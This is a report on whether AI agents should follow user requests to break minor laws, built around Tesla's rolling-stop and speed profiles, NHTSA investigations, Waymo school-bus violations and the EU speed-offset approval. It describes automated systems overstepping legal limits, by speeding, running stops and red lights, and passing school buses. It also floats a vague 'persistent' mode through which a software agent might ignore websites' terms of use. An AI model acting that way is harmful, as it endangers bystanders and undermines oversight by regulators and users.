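# Should AI agents obey users who ask them to break minor laws?

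## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, in software or in the physical world, to carry out tasks, rather than only producing text. Some agents drive cars; others browse websites, fill in forms and buy things. Designers must decide what an agent does when its user asks for something illegal. Few people dispute that it should refuse to commit serious crimes. Requests to break minor laws are harder to settle, because people break these laws all the time and mostly think little of it.

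A driver in a 50 km/h zone might tell the car to drive at 55. A user might tell a software agent to collect prices from an online shop whose terms of use forbid automated collection. The driver could press the accelerator instead, and the user could write a short script. In either case, there would most likely be no consequences.

One argument for obeying is that an adult who speeds a little takes a known risk of a known fine, and a car that refuses to speed removes a choice that police often tolerate in practice. One argument for refusing is that other people on the road never agreed to the risk, and a designer's decision to allow speeding affects every car that runs the software, not just one driver's. Even O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), lawyers who argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that agents doing high-stakes government work should refuse illegal orders, add that perfect obedience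 to many laws "is not necessary and is likely suboptimal".

### Agents and principals

The principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts, which in both requests means the user. Lawyers have long used "principal" and "agent" for people, and *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a law review article, borrows from the rules that govern them. A human agent must generally follow the principal's lawful instructions, but has no duty to follow any instruction that could expose the agent to criminal, civil or administrative sanctions. On its face, that includes an instruction that could lead to a parking ticket. A courier may therefore refuse to double-park, but one who agrees is personally liable for the ticket. An AI agent has no money or licence to lose, so personal liability has no effect on it.

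It is also unclear whether an AI agent can break a law at all, because laws impose duties on persons and AI agents are not persons. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan compare telling AI agents to follow the law, as things stand, with telling cows to follow it. O'Keefe and colleagues adopt the usual convention that an AI agent violates the law if a human who did the same thing would probably be violating it.

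O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, use a narrower definition of an AI agent than the one above. They mean a system that can do anything a person can do in front of a computer, as well as a human expert can, and they treat robotics as a separate field. They call this definition illustrative and expect that actual policy would need a broader one. The narrow definition excludes cars, which matters for any argument that applies conclusions about cars to software.

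### What makes a law minor

A minor law is a legal rule whose breach normally brings a small fine or no penalty. This report defines the term by penalty because legislatures write penalties down. In ordinary speech, people also call a law minor when breaking it does little expected harm (the chance of harm multiplied by its severity) or when hardly anyone enforces it.

A law may be called minor because the penalty is small, because breaking it does little harm, or because it is rarely enforced. These often go together, but not always. Overstaying a parking meter by ten minutes brings a small fine and does almost no harm, yet wardens may enforce the rule every day. Rolling through a stop sign also risks only a small fine, and police will seldom be there to see it, but it can kill a child who is crossing. In the United States, opening a letter to a previous tenant out of curiosity can be a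 federal crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, although the harm is usually slight and prosecutions are rare. An agent that lets users waive "minor" laws will therefore behave quite differently depending on which meaning its designer chooses. If the designer goes by the penalty, the agent will roll through the stop sign and leave the letter sealed, but if the designer goes by expected harm, it might well do the reverse.

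Weak enforcement is the least reliable reason for calling a law minor, because it can mean that a legislature never wanted the rule applied to the letter, or only that the police are short of staff. Enforcement also changes when machines do the complying. O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants at the workshop on law-following AI discussed recent work on what would happen if comprehensive automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement of the European Union's data protection rules. Rules that authorities had rarely applied could take effect in practice, even where legislators never intended them to. A car that never exceeds the speed limit similarly comes close to perfect enforcement, in which every breach is prevented or punished, against its own driver. The proceedings also record that people often chafe at perfect enforcement, even of traffic laws they approve of.

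Lawyers have long distinguished acts that are wrong in themselves (*malum in se*), such as assault or theft, from acts that are wrong only because a law prohibits them (*malum prohibitum*). A standard example of the second kind is driving on the left in France, where the only thing wrong with the left side of the road is that everyone else is using the right. Speeding belongs partly to each. Driving too fast to stop for a pedestrian is wrong in itself, but the limit is 50 rather than 55 only because somebody had to choose a number. The price-collecting agent is in a similar position. Reading public prices wrongs nobody in any obvious way, but sending so many requests that the shop's site goes down does damage, whether or not the terms of use prohibit it.

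The branch of law a rule belongs to also matters. A crime is an offence against the public that the state prosecutes, and a conviction can sometimes lead to prison. A civil infraction is a breach of public rules that normally ends in a fine and no criminal record. A breach of contract is a wrong to the other party, who may sue for losses or let it go. The same conduct can fall into different categories in different places. For example, driving 5 km/h too fast is a criminal offence in England, an administrative one in Germany and a noncriminal infraction in Florida.

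The shop's terms of use are at most a contract, and only if the user has accepted them in a way a court would recognise. The shop can block the agent or sue, but the police would not be involved. If the agent also bypassed a login or gathered personal data, criminal or data protection law might apply as well. So the second request is only sometimes a request to break a law in the sense that the first is. O'Keefe and colleagues count breaches of contract among the legal violations an agent could commit at a computer, alongside crimes, torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) and civil violations of public law. That is a reasonable way to draw up a list, but a shop can waive a promise made to it, while neighbours have no power to waive a speed limit.

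### Orders, means and settings

An illegal order is an instruction that itself requires breaking the law. Illegal means are unlawful steps that an agent takes to carry out a lawful task. Telling a self-driving car to "do 55" in a 50 zone is an illegal order. "Get me to the station by six" is a lawful order, but if the car speeds to arrive on time, it has used illegal means. Similarly, a user may tell an agent to collect prices from a shop whose terms forbid it, or may ask only for the cheapest price and let the agent choose its sources.

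European vehicle rules contain a similar distinction. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, sets technical requirements for cars that help with steering and speed. It is stricter about manoeuvres the system starts than about those the driver starts. A system that starts a manoeuvre itself must be designed to follow national traffic rules. When the driver starts the manoeuvre, the system only assists and does not ensure that it is legal. The driver remains responsible in both cases.

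In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because people leave things unsaid. O'Keefe and colleagues quote Nils Köbis, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, who observed that people who delegate unethical work usually do not order anyone to break a rule. They state the result they want and do not look at how it is achieved. Strictly speaking, a user who demands that a forty-minute journey take thirty minutes has not ordered anything illegal.

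Violations also differ in where they come from. In a user-selectable violation, the product offers illegal behaviour as a setting and performs it when the user chooses it, as Tesla's driving software has done with speeding and rolling stops. A maker can also build in a violation without giving the user a choice, for instance by programming every car to keep pace with speeding traffic. Or a system can learn a violation that nobody chose, such as rolling through stop signs, because engineers trained it on recordings of human drivers who do this.

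Responsibility for a breach is easiest to trace when the breach is offered as a setting, because the maker foresaw it, wrote code for it and labelled it, and the user then selected it. But the developer of an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language has no list of the breaches users may ask for, and can only decide in general terms how the agent should respond. This is one reason to be careful about applying a ruling on a car's menu setting to a conversation with a software agent.

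### Who is driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from a professional body of vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere a human could drive). The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at different levels during a trip. Most of the argument about law-breaking cars concerns Levels 2 and 4.

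At Level 2, which SAE names partial driving automation, the system steers and controls speed while a human watches the road, responds to what the system misses and supervises throughout. That human is the driver, and remains so while neglecting the job. UNECE calls such products driver control assistance systems, or driver assistance for short, although SAE keeps the name "driver assistance" for Level 1, where the system handles either steering or speed but not both. SAE's chart for the public, which appeared in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), has the words "You are driving" for these features, even with feet off the pedals and no hand steering. At Level 4, a driverless system does all of the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped city district or a motorway, and brings the car to a safe state by itself if something fails. Anyone on board is a passenger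 and may be asleep. (Level 3 lies between them: the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over on request.)

SAE calls its levels "technical rather than legal", so they don't determine who is legally responsible for the driving. For Level 2, the law follows the technical definition, and UNECE states repeatedly in Regulation 171 that the driver remains responsible. Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that "the human remains 100% legally responsible for every action the vehicle takes" while the system does more and more of the driving, and people are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works.

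The law for Level 4 is newer and varies by place. Under Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024), the automated driving system counts as the vehicle's operator once engaged, whether or not a person is inside. In California, police may instead issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car commits a moving violation, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that driverless cars in the state had broken traffic rules and "gotten away with it" before this procedure took effect on 1 July 2026.

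A software agent fits neither level well. Its user often gives an instruction and then does something else, like a passenger at Level 4, but may also have ordered the act that breaks the rule, like a driver at Level 2.

### Recall and type approval

In the United States, regulators deal with a car's design mainly after it is on sale, through the safety recall. *Vehicle Recalls*, a guide from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, gives two grounds for a recall, an unreasonable safety risk or a failure to meet minimum safety standards. Either the maker or the agency can decide that a vehicle meets one of these grounds. Many cases begin with owners' complaints, and if several describe the same fault, the agency may open an investigation. According to NHTSA (2026), the investigation ends when the agency recommends a recall to the maker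 or finds no safety defect. In a recall, the maker must repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the owner, and a software repair can be an over-the-air update. The statute, as quoted in NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects & Recalls*, defines safety in terms of "unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance. That test does not mention traffic law, so an official who objects to a setting that breaks the speed limit has to argue that the setting is dangerous or fails a vehicle standard.

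Under type approval, the European method, officials decide whether to approve a vehicle type before it is sold. The maker applies to an approval authority, submits documents describing the system's design and provides a representative vehicle for testing. For driver assistance under Regulation 171, the authority also audits the maker's safety work and tests the system on a track and on public roads, and the maker has to monitor its cars once they are in use. If the vehicle type meets the requirements, the authority must approve it. Other countries that have joined the 1958 treaty underlying the regulation (United Nations, 2024) then recognise that approval. Because the requirements are written beforehand, their drafters have to take a position on law-breaking features. In Regulation 171, UNECE bars a default setting that would keep the car a chosen amount above the detected speed limit. The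 drafters also accept that manoeuvres started by the system may not fully comply with traffic rules, because the rules differ so much between countries, and they rely on the driver to correct for this. For Level 4 systems, which have no such driver, makers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and real-world trials under the first global regulations for driverless systems, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

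### Why cars

Cars are the best-documented case of machines that break small laws on request, partly because the breaches are easy to measure. A car measures its own speed, so anyone with the data can tell whether it broke the limit and by how much. Even a rolling stop can be identified by checking whether the wheels stopped turning. Regulators have also had to write down what they will accept, and often why, because a maker needs approval to sell a speeding feature in Europe and risks a recall if it sells one in America.

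The rule that the price-collecting agent would break is a paragraph of prose that a court might or might not enforce. Nobody measures the breach, and no authority has to approve the agent before it visits the shop. The harms differ as well, since a speeding car can kill someone, while the agent mostly uses some of the shop's bandwidth and reduces its bargaining power. Decisions about cars are good evidence of how regulators reason when a product offers to break a rule for its user, but they don't settle what a software agent should do. Applying one to a software agent requires a separate argument about whether the danger, the supervision and the user's choice are alike in the two cases.

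## When a car offers law-breaking as a setting

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, which the driver has to supervise. From October 2020 until early 2022, test versions of FSD deliberately rolled through some stop signs if the driver had chosen a profile that allowed it. Tesla removed the feature after the federal regulator, NHTSA, asked about it. In October 2025 Tesla released a profile named Mad Max, which drives faster than the other profiles and can exceed the speed limit, and it stayed on sale. Both features let drivers choose to break ordinary traffic rules, so the difference in treatment needs explaining.

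### The rolling stop

Tesla released a feature that let its cars pass through an all-way stop, an intersection where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without first coming to a halt. Tesla described it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the form a carmaker files when it recalls vehicles. The feature arrived on 20 October 2020 in an over-the-air update for a small group of owners testing the beta version of Full Self-Driving (FSD). *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs* (Stumpf, 2022) dates the release a year later, but Tesla's chronology and the firmware number, which begins with 2020, both support the earlier date.

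Seven conditions had to hold at once for the car to roll through a stop sign. The driver had to have enabled the function in the profile settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. Every road entering the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h) or less. The software also had to find sufficient visibility and detect no relevant moving cars nearby and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

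Tesla's software was in one sense more careful than the drivers it imitated, since few people check the speed limits on the side roads before rolling through a stop sign. But Stumpf pointed out that the conditions only help if the car recognises its surroundings correctly. If the software missed a cyclist, it treated the condition about cyclists as met, and the car rolled through the stop sign.

Accounts differ on which profiles switched the function on. Insurance Journal, carrying a Reuters story, mentioned only a profile named "Assertive", and Tesla's form refers to "FSD Beta Profile settings" without naming any. The best evidence is the text shown to drivers in the car. According to Stumpf, both "Average" and "Assertive" came with a notice that the car "may perform rolling stops". So drivers who chose Average got rolling stops too. Those who read the notice first did agree to them, but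 that is a weaker choice than flipping a switch labelled "roll through stop signs", because each profile also changed other things about how the car drove.

The feature attracted attention on social media, and several Twitter users complained directly to NHTSA. Tesla met the agency on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable the function. The recall covered 53,822 cars in the United States. Tesla reported that 100 per cent of them had the defect, since they all ran software containing the same function. Owners only had to install an update in February. Tesla's notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, describes the recall as issued "proactively", although Tesla made the decision the day after its second meeting with the regulator.

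Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues". He said the car slowed to about 2 mph, a slow walk, and carried on if the view was clear and there were no cars or pedestrians. The limit in Tesla's own form was 5.6 mph, which is closer to a jog.

In Musk's favor, Tesla knew of no crash, injury or death related to the feature. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Insurance Journal reported that the number of cars with FSD Beta had grown from a few thousand at the end of September 2021 to nearly 60,000 in January 2022, so most of them had been able to roll through stop signs for less than four months. A modest increase in a rare kind of accident could easily fail to show up in that time. The regulator also had no accidents to show that the feature was dangerous.

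### Is breaking the law a defect?

Stop signs are a matter of state law, which NHTSA does not enforce. Most states require a full stop, so the feature was illegal in most of the country, but Tesla did not mention traffic law in its recall form. It also reported no breach of a federal vehicle standard, which leaves the other ground for a recall, an unreasonable risk to safety.

The argument for the recall has three steps. First, a feature can be defective even when it works exactly as its maker intended. NHTSA said, in a statement quoted by Insurance Journal, that the defects prohibited by federal law include "intentional design choices that are unsafe". Second, Tesla identified the danger when it wrote in the form that entering an all-way stop without stopping completely "may increase the risk of collision". Third, nobody has to wait for a crash, because the statute is about risk.

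On paper, then, a setting is not a safety defect just because it breaks the law. A car that overstayed parking meters on its owner's instructions would be acting illegally, but it would be hard to call that a safety defect. A setting that made the brakes unreliable would be a defect even if it were legal.

But in the rolling-stop case there was very little evidence of risk. The form contains one sentence on it, with no test results and no estimate of how much more dangerous rolling is than stopping. The statute also requires the risk to be *unreasonable*, whereas "may increase the risk" applies to many things a car can do, including driving at night, so the argument needs a further reason to call the risk unreasonable.

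State legislatures have already decided that drivers must stop completely at stop signs, and people who cross the road rely on it. An official can treat the rule as a settled judgement about how much risk is acceptable, instead of reassessing that risk for each product. On this view, breaking the law is evidence of danger, but not a defect in itself. American courts often reason similarly in injury cases, where breaking a safety law can count as proof of carelessness.

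Weighing the risk against the benefit can lead to the same result without relying on the law. A rolling stop saves a few seconds. If the extra risk falls on pedestrians and other drivers, who get nothing in return, even a small increase may be unreasonable.

The recall doesn't show which of these arguments NHTSA relied on, because Tesla agreed to it before the agency had to publish a formal finding, and no court reviewed one. Tesla states in the recall form that it decided voluntarily. The case is therefore decent evidence of what the regulator will object to, but a weak precedent.

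A year later, in February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with FSD Beta. In its summary of the danger, NHTSA referred to software that let a car exceed speed limits or cross intersections in an unlawful or unpredictable way. This time the agency included unlawfulness in its description of the risk, but still as a reason to expect crashes.

A regulator has good reasons to distinguish traffic violations from safety defects. Traffic codes differ from state to state, and some of their rules have little to do with safety. If every violation were a defect, a federal agency would end up enforcing fifty state codes through recalls, and it would come close to perfect enforcement of rules that the states themselves apply with some discretion. But if officials must prove that breaking each rule is dangerous, a carmaker can break a rule until enough people have been hurt to make the statistics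 convincing. Stop signs exist partly so that drivers don't decide at each corner whether they need to stop, and it is not clear why a software company should get to make that decision.

### From Sloth to Mad Max

Unlike the rolling stop, the speed profiles that Tesla introduced in October 2025 each set a general style of driving. They run from Sloth through Chill, Standard and Hurry to Mad Max. Sloth drives more slowly than Chill and chooses lanes more conservatively. Mad Max drives faster than Hurry and changes lanes more often. None of the profiles is labelled as a way to break the speed limit, but drivers soon reported that cars in Mad Max exceeded it.

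Earlier versions of FSD had a speed offset, with which the driver chose how far above the detected limit the car could go. Tesla removed this control in the United States when it moved to the new profiles, so the driver now picks a temperament and the software picks the speed. (European regulators have approached offsets in their own way.)

One plausible reason for the change is engineering. The right speed on an empty motorway may be wrong on a crowded one with the same limit, so software that takes account of traffic can do better than a fixed percentage. Another plausible reason is legal, since a driver who enters "15% over the limit" in a menu creates a written record that both the maker and the driver expected the car to speed, which choosing "Hurry" does not. Both reasons are inferences from the design, and the first would be enough to explain the change. Whatever Tesla's motive, the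 new menu makes the violation harder to see and moves part of the decision about how much to speed from the driver to the company.

NHTSA could only react to Mad Max after its release, because the agency "does not pre-approve new technologies or vehicle systems". It had said so when it contacted Tesla about its robotaxis in June 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025). In late October, NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather information about the mode, and that the human behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for driving the car and complying with traffic laws.

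The driver is responsible in every Level 2 system, so that does little to explain why a speeding mode may stay on sale. The driver was just as responsible in 2022, when Stumpf noted that drivers who let FSD roll through a stop sign were potentially breaking the law themselves. Tesla recalled the feature anyway. The driver's responsibility makes the driver likely to get the ticket, but it doesn't settle whether the maker should have offered the setting.

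### Violations that surprise the driver

By then NHTSA had already opened a much larger investigation into FSD and traffic law. It began on 7 October 2025 and covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. Carrier Management (2025) reported that Tesla issued an update to the software the week the investigation began. When it opened the case, NHTSA had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and knew of no deaths, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025).

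Most of the reports were of two kinds. Some cars drove through red lights, and six of these incidents ended in collisions, four of them with injuries. At least some of these cars had stopped at the light and then set off while it was still red. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to address it there. Other cars entered lanes of oncoming traffic, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn into a road despite wrong-way signs. Some cars were also reported to have gone straight from turn-only lanes.

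No driver had chosen any of this from a menu, and that mattered to the regulator. NHTSA wrote that the driver "remains fully responsible at all times for driving the vehicle", and that the investigation would therefore focus on whether FSD does things so unexpectedly that they "forestall the driver's supervision". If the law relies on a human to catch the system's mistakes, the system must give that human a fair chance to catch them, and a car that suddenly drives into the intersection after waiting at a red light does not.

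By this reasoning, Mad Max is less of a problem than an accidental violation, because a driver who selects a fast profile and watches the speed climb has had plenty of warning and can brake at any time. Deliberate speeding is usually morally worse than an honest mistake, but NHTSA regulates products, and its concern here is whether the driver and car together work as advertised.

In NHTSA's next document, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 3 December, the number of reports had risen to 80: 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 reports under a standing order that requires companies to tell NHTSA about certain crashes. The letter defines the "alleged defect" as FSD responding to signals, signs or lane markings in a way that "may constitute a traffic violation", *or* failing to give the driver adequate warning of what it is about to do. Taken literally, the "or"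 means that a violation counts even when the driver had ample warning. This is the nearest NHTSA has come in the investigation to treating illegality itself as the defect, but the definition is only for collecting information. Elsewhere in the letter, the agency asks Tesla what risk the alleged defect poses and whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

The letter lists running red lights, entering opposing lanes, misusing lanes and ignoring signals at railway crossings as violations, but not speeding. The definition could be stretched to cover speeding, since speed limits are posted on signs, and NHTSA had said in October that it might consider other kinds of violation. But it does not seem to have been looking for them. In the letter, NHTSA asks for 33 pieces of information about each complaint or report, even the time between the first alert and the violation. It does not ask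 which speed profile the driver had selected, as investigators probably would have if they had suspected the profiles.

The investigation has moved slowly. Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but the company told NHTSA that it had 8,313 records to review by hand and could manage about 300 a day, according to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026). It obtained an extension to 23 February, and then another to 9 March for vehicle data and video. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reports that in early September 2026 the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and that no recall had followed. Condon also listed it as open in an Associated Press report from the same week, *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026). NHTSA can close the case, seek a recall or move to a fuller engineering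 analysis. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis in a separate FSD investigation into crashes in poor visibility, Electrek reported.

### Violations with no driver at all

In 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis drove past stopped school buses, although state laws generally require traffic to stop while a bus is letting children on or off. Waymo did not offer this as a setting, and its passengers had not asked for it. The company filed a voluntary recall within weeks, as Electrek noted in an unflattering comparison with Tesla.

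The comparison is a little unfair, since Waymo had to correct one manoeuvre in a fleet it operates itself, while the Tesla investigation covers several kinds of violation in nearly 2.9 million cars. Still, Waymo had far less room to argue. It could not say that a human was supervising or that the passenger had chosen the behaviour. The danger also hardly needed proving, because the rule exists to protect children who may step out from behind the bus. Since the behaviour was clearly dangerous as well as illegal, the case does not help much with the question of whether illegality alone is enough for a recall.

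A more revealing test may come from Tesla's driverless taxis. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles, four incidents and no crashes. The petitioner's evidence is three links to video footage. NHTSA has yet to decide whether the petition warrants an investigation. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, puts the deadline for that decision at around 21 January 2027.

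If the agency investigates, it will have to address speeding without a responsible driver to point to and, as in the rolling-stop case, without any crashes to rely on.

### Why one setting went and the other stayed

| Behaviour | Did a user choose it? | Supervising driver? | Federal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD rolling stops | Yes, through a profile | Yes | Recall in January 2022 |
| FSD speed profiles | Yes, through a profile | Yes | Questions to Tesla; still on sale |
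| FSD red lights and wrong lanes | No | Yes | Investigation open in September 2026 |
| Waymo and school buses | No | No | Voluntary recall |
| Tesla robotaxis in school zones (alleged) | No sign of it | No | Petition under review |

The first two rows of the table match on both counts but ended differently. The difference might lie in how useful the driver's supervision is, since the mere presence of a supervising driver can't explain it. Speed builds up gradually and stays on the display, so a driver has time to object. A rolling stop is over in a few seconds, and the driver finds out that the car won't stop only when it fails to. The notice in the menu said that the car "may" roll, which doesn't help the driver predict what it will do at the next corner. This explanation would fit NHTSA's later interest in surprise, but the agency did not give it as a reason in 2022.

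The speed limit is also as clear a rule as the stop sign, since 56 mph in a 55 mph zone is plainly over the limit. The settings differ in how often using them breaks the law. Whenever the rolling-stop function operated, the car did what most states prohibit. A car in Mad Max can spend an hour in a traffic jam without speeding, and the profile also governs lane changes, which are usually legal. It is much easier to demand the removal of a function that has no lawful use in most of the country. The old speed offset was closer to the rolling stop, because setting it above zero had no purpose except to exceed the limit.

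Drivers routinely speed and roll through stop signs, so custom doesn't separate the two settings either. But custom gives a maker a better argument for speeding. If everyone else is driving at 65 in a 55 zone, the maker can argue that a car doing 55 is a hazard and that some speeding makes it safer. Whether or not that argument is right, there is no good equivalent for stop signs, because a car that stops completely at an empty intersection mostly just annoys the driver behind it. So if the legal test is whether a risk is unreasonable, the maker of a speeding car can at least claim a benefit to weigh against the risk.

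Enforcement policy supports the same conclusion. Police often ignore a few miles per hour over the limit, and a regulator might hesitate to declare a car defective for doing what officers let pass. This can't be the whole explanation, because police also ignore plenty of rolling stops, and their tolerance for slight speeding would not excuse a car that goes well over the limit. Police tend to be less tolerant in school zones, which may be why the petition about Tesla's robotaxis focuses on those zones.

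Some of what looks like a legal distinction between the two episodes may only reflect what NHTSA and Tesla each thought was worth a dispute. The episodes were almost four years apart and fell under different administrations, so the agency's priorities may have changed. Tesla agreed to drop the rolling stop ten days after its first meeting with NHTSA, perhaps because it was a minor feature and easy to give up. Tesla might well have fought to keep speeding, because speed matters much more to customers, who would notice at once if their cars never exceeded the limit.

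The speed profiles probably survived when the rolling stop did not because they have lawful uses and a safety argument in their favour, while the rolling stop had neither. If so, regulators have given makers a reason to be vague. Tesla described the rolling stop precisely, with seven conditions and a maximum speed, which made it easy to identify and remove. The "Mad Max" speed profile specifies almost nothing, and it survived. The same incentive could easily arise for software agents, although this is an inference and no regulator has ruled on it. A developer who offered a switch labelled "ignore websites' terms of use" would invite scrutiny, but might get the same behaviour with much less of it by offering a "persistent" mode and leaving the agent to work out what persistence requires.

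## How much law-breaking to allow: the European speed offset

American regulators have never had to say how far above the limit a car may drive at its owner's request, because Tesla could release its speed profiles without their approval. Tesla did need approval in Europe, where the Dutch vehicle authority in April 2026 approved a setting that let drivers choose a speed up to 50% above the limit. In November it approved a cut to 10%. A committee of EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December 2026, and at least one government body has asked that no offset be allowed.

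### Four kinds of tolerance

People who defend driving "a little over the limit" may mean any of four margins, and a good argument for one may not support another.

One margin covers measurement error. UN rules let a speedometer read too high but never too low, so a driver whose display shows 55 km/h may really be doing 50. Euro NCAP (2025), which rates vehicle safety, defines true speed and indicated speed separately in a test protocol for trucks. UNECE's Regulation 171 lets makers of driver assistance systems apply "technically reasonable tolerances" if they declare them to the approval authority, and gives speedometer inaccuracy as its example. German police similarly subtract 3 km/h from radar readings below 100 km/h. These allowances protect drivers from being punished for instrument errors, but they don't permit speeding.

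Police leniency goes further, because officers let off some drivers they know were speeding. In England, national police guidance has long suggested acting only when a driver exceeds the limit by 10% plus 2 mph, which makes 35 mph the usual threshold in a 30 mph zone. A driver at 34 mph is still committing an offence, and an officer may stop them, for example outside a school.

A maker creates another margin by letting the user choose to exceed the limit. With a speed offset, the user chooses a percentage over the limit, up to a maximum set by the maker. Where a product needs approval, a regulator decides how much of this to accept.

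A 10% speed offset doesn't always fit within the margin police allow. In a German 30 km/h zone, a car with this offset drives at 33, and police subtract 3 km/h from the measured speed, which brings it back to 30. In a 50 zone, the same car drives at 55 and police record 52, which can bring a fine. Software also uses the margin differently from a person. Drivers who aim for 50 and drift up to 53 rely on leniency to cover their lapses. A car that aims for 55 because it expects leniency has used up the margin in advance, leaving none for errors.

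### The Dutch approval

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD on 10 April 2026 after more than eighteen months of testing. FSD does not meet every requirement in Regulation 171, so Tesla applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), a presentation by two RDW officials, lists the conditions for an exemption. The manufacturer must explain why the technology is incompatible with existing rules, describe measures that make it at least as safe as technology that meets those rules, and present tests that prove this.

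Approvals of this kind are provisional. This one applied at first only in the Netherlands, although other member states could choose to recognise it. For it to apply across the EU, the European Commission must authorise it after national governments vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. At least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour.

The European version of FSD lacks the American profiles from Sloth to Mad Max. Tesla instead offered two speed functions, Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal (2026). The Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) described both in June. Speed Offset raised the car's maximum speed to as much as 50% above the detected limit. The car still adjusted its speed to the situation below that maximum, but it could end up well over the limit. Contextual Max Speed let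 the car adapt to other traffic when the detected limit was uncertain or inaccurate.

On Finnish motorways, the car could not exceed the maximum of 120 km/h whatever offset the driver chose. So the offset gave no extra speed on the fastest motorways, but it allowed 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, where people walk and cycle.

Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's file of evidence for the exemption, summarises five requests. Four concern hands-free driving, manoeuvres that the system starts itself and the forces it may produce in bends. The fifth would let the car exceed the detected limit "in certain cases" to suit the surrounding traffic, which matches Contextual Max Speed. None of the summaries mentions an offset that the driver chooses, so the offset's legal basis is less visible, although it breaks the law more openly than Contextual Max Speed does.

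RDW had plenty of evidence about the system as a whole. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 of RDW's own test runs, over 3,000 hours of testing and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. RDW also made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly. By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

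This is reassuring about frequent failures but is weak evidence about deaths, because Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, and ordinary traffic would produce about 0.1 deaths over the same distance. The figure also doesn't separate kilometres driven above the limit from the rest.

### From 50% to 10%

Several governments objected to the 50% offset. Sweden objected most directly. On 30 April the Swedish Transport Administration, which runs the country's roads, wrote to the committee asking for the function to be removed. Germany was willing to accept a smaller offset. Its vote matters because it has nearly a fifth of the EU's population, and governments that represent more than 35% of that population can block the approval. France had also raised doubts, and together the two countries have about a third.

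*Germany Reaches an Agreement with Tesla and Plans to Approve FSD Soon* (Herger, 2026) reports that the German transport ministry announced an agreement with Tesla on 6 October. The ministry would let drivers manually adjust the speed to as much as 10% above the limit while monitoring the car. It also required Tesla to rename the system.

Four weeks later, on 3 November, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). RDW's notice uses the system's new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the fullest account of the speed changes. The maximum offset falls from 50% to 10% and returns to 0% every time the car starts. Other speed-related functions are off by default. Tesla is sending the changes over the air to cars with its HW4 hardware.

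凤凰网 reported that RDW had concluded the changes would not harm the system's driving and that its April approval did not need amending. So RDW accepted a product change that Tesla had requested and that also met Germany's conditions, without finding that 50% had been unsafe. The 10% figure looks like the result of a negotiation over votes, and the reports of the deal include no safety calculation favouring 10% over 5% or 15%.

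The 10% figure has some precedent in Regulation 171. When a car proposes a lane change to its driver, it must assume that a vehicle approaching from behind is travelling at 10% over the limit, or at 130 km/h if that is lower. UNECE therefore already expects a careful system to allow for other drivers speeding by 10%. This doesn't justify the car itself speeding, but it gives some idea of how far over the limit regulators think normal driving extends.

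### Does the offset break the rules?

On 29 September, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026) said that the offset breached UN and EU rules, and called on the Commission and member states to reject both speed functions.

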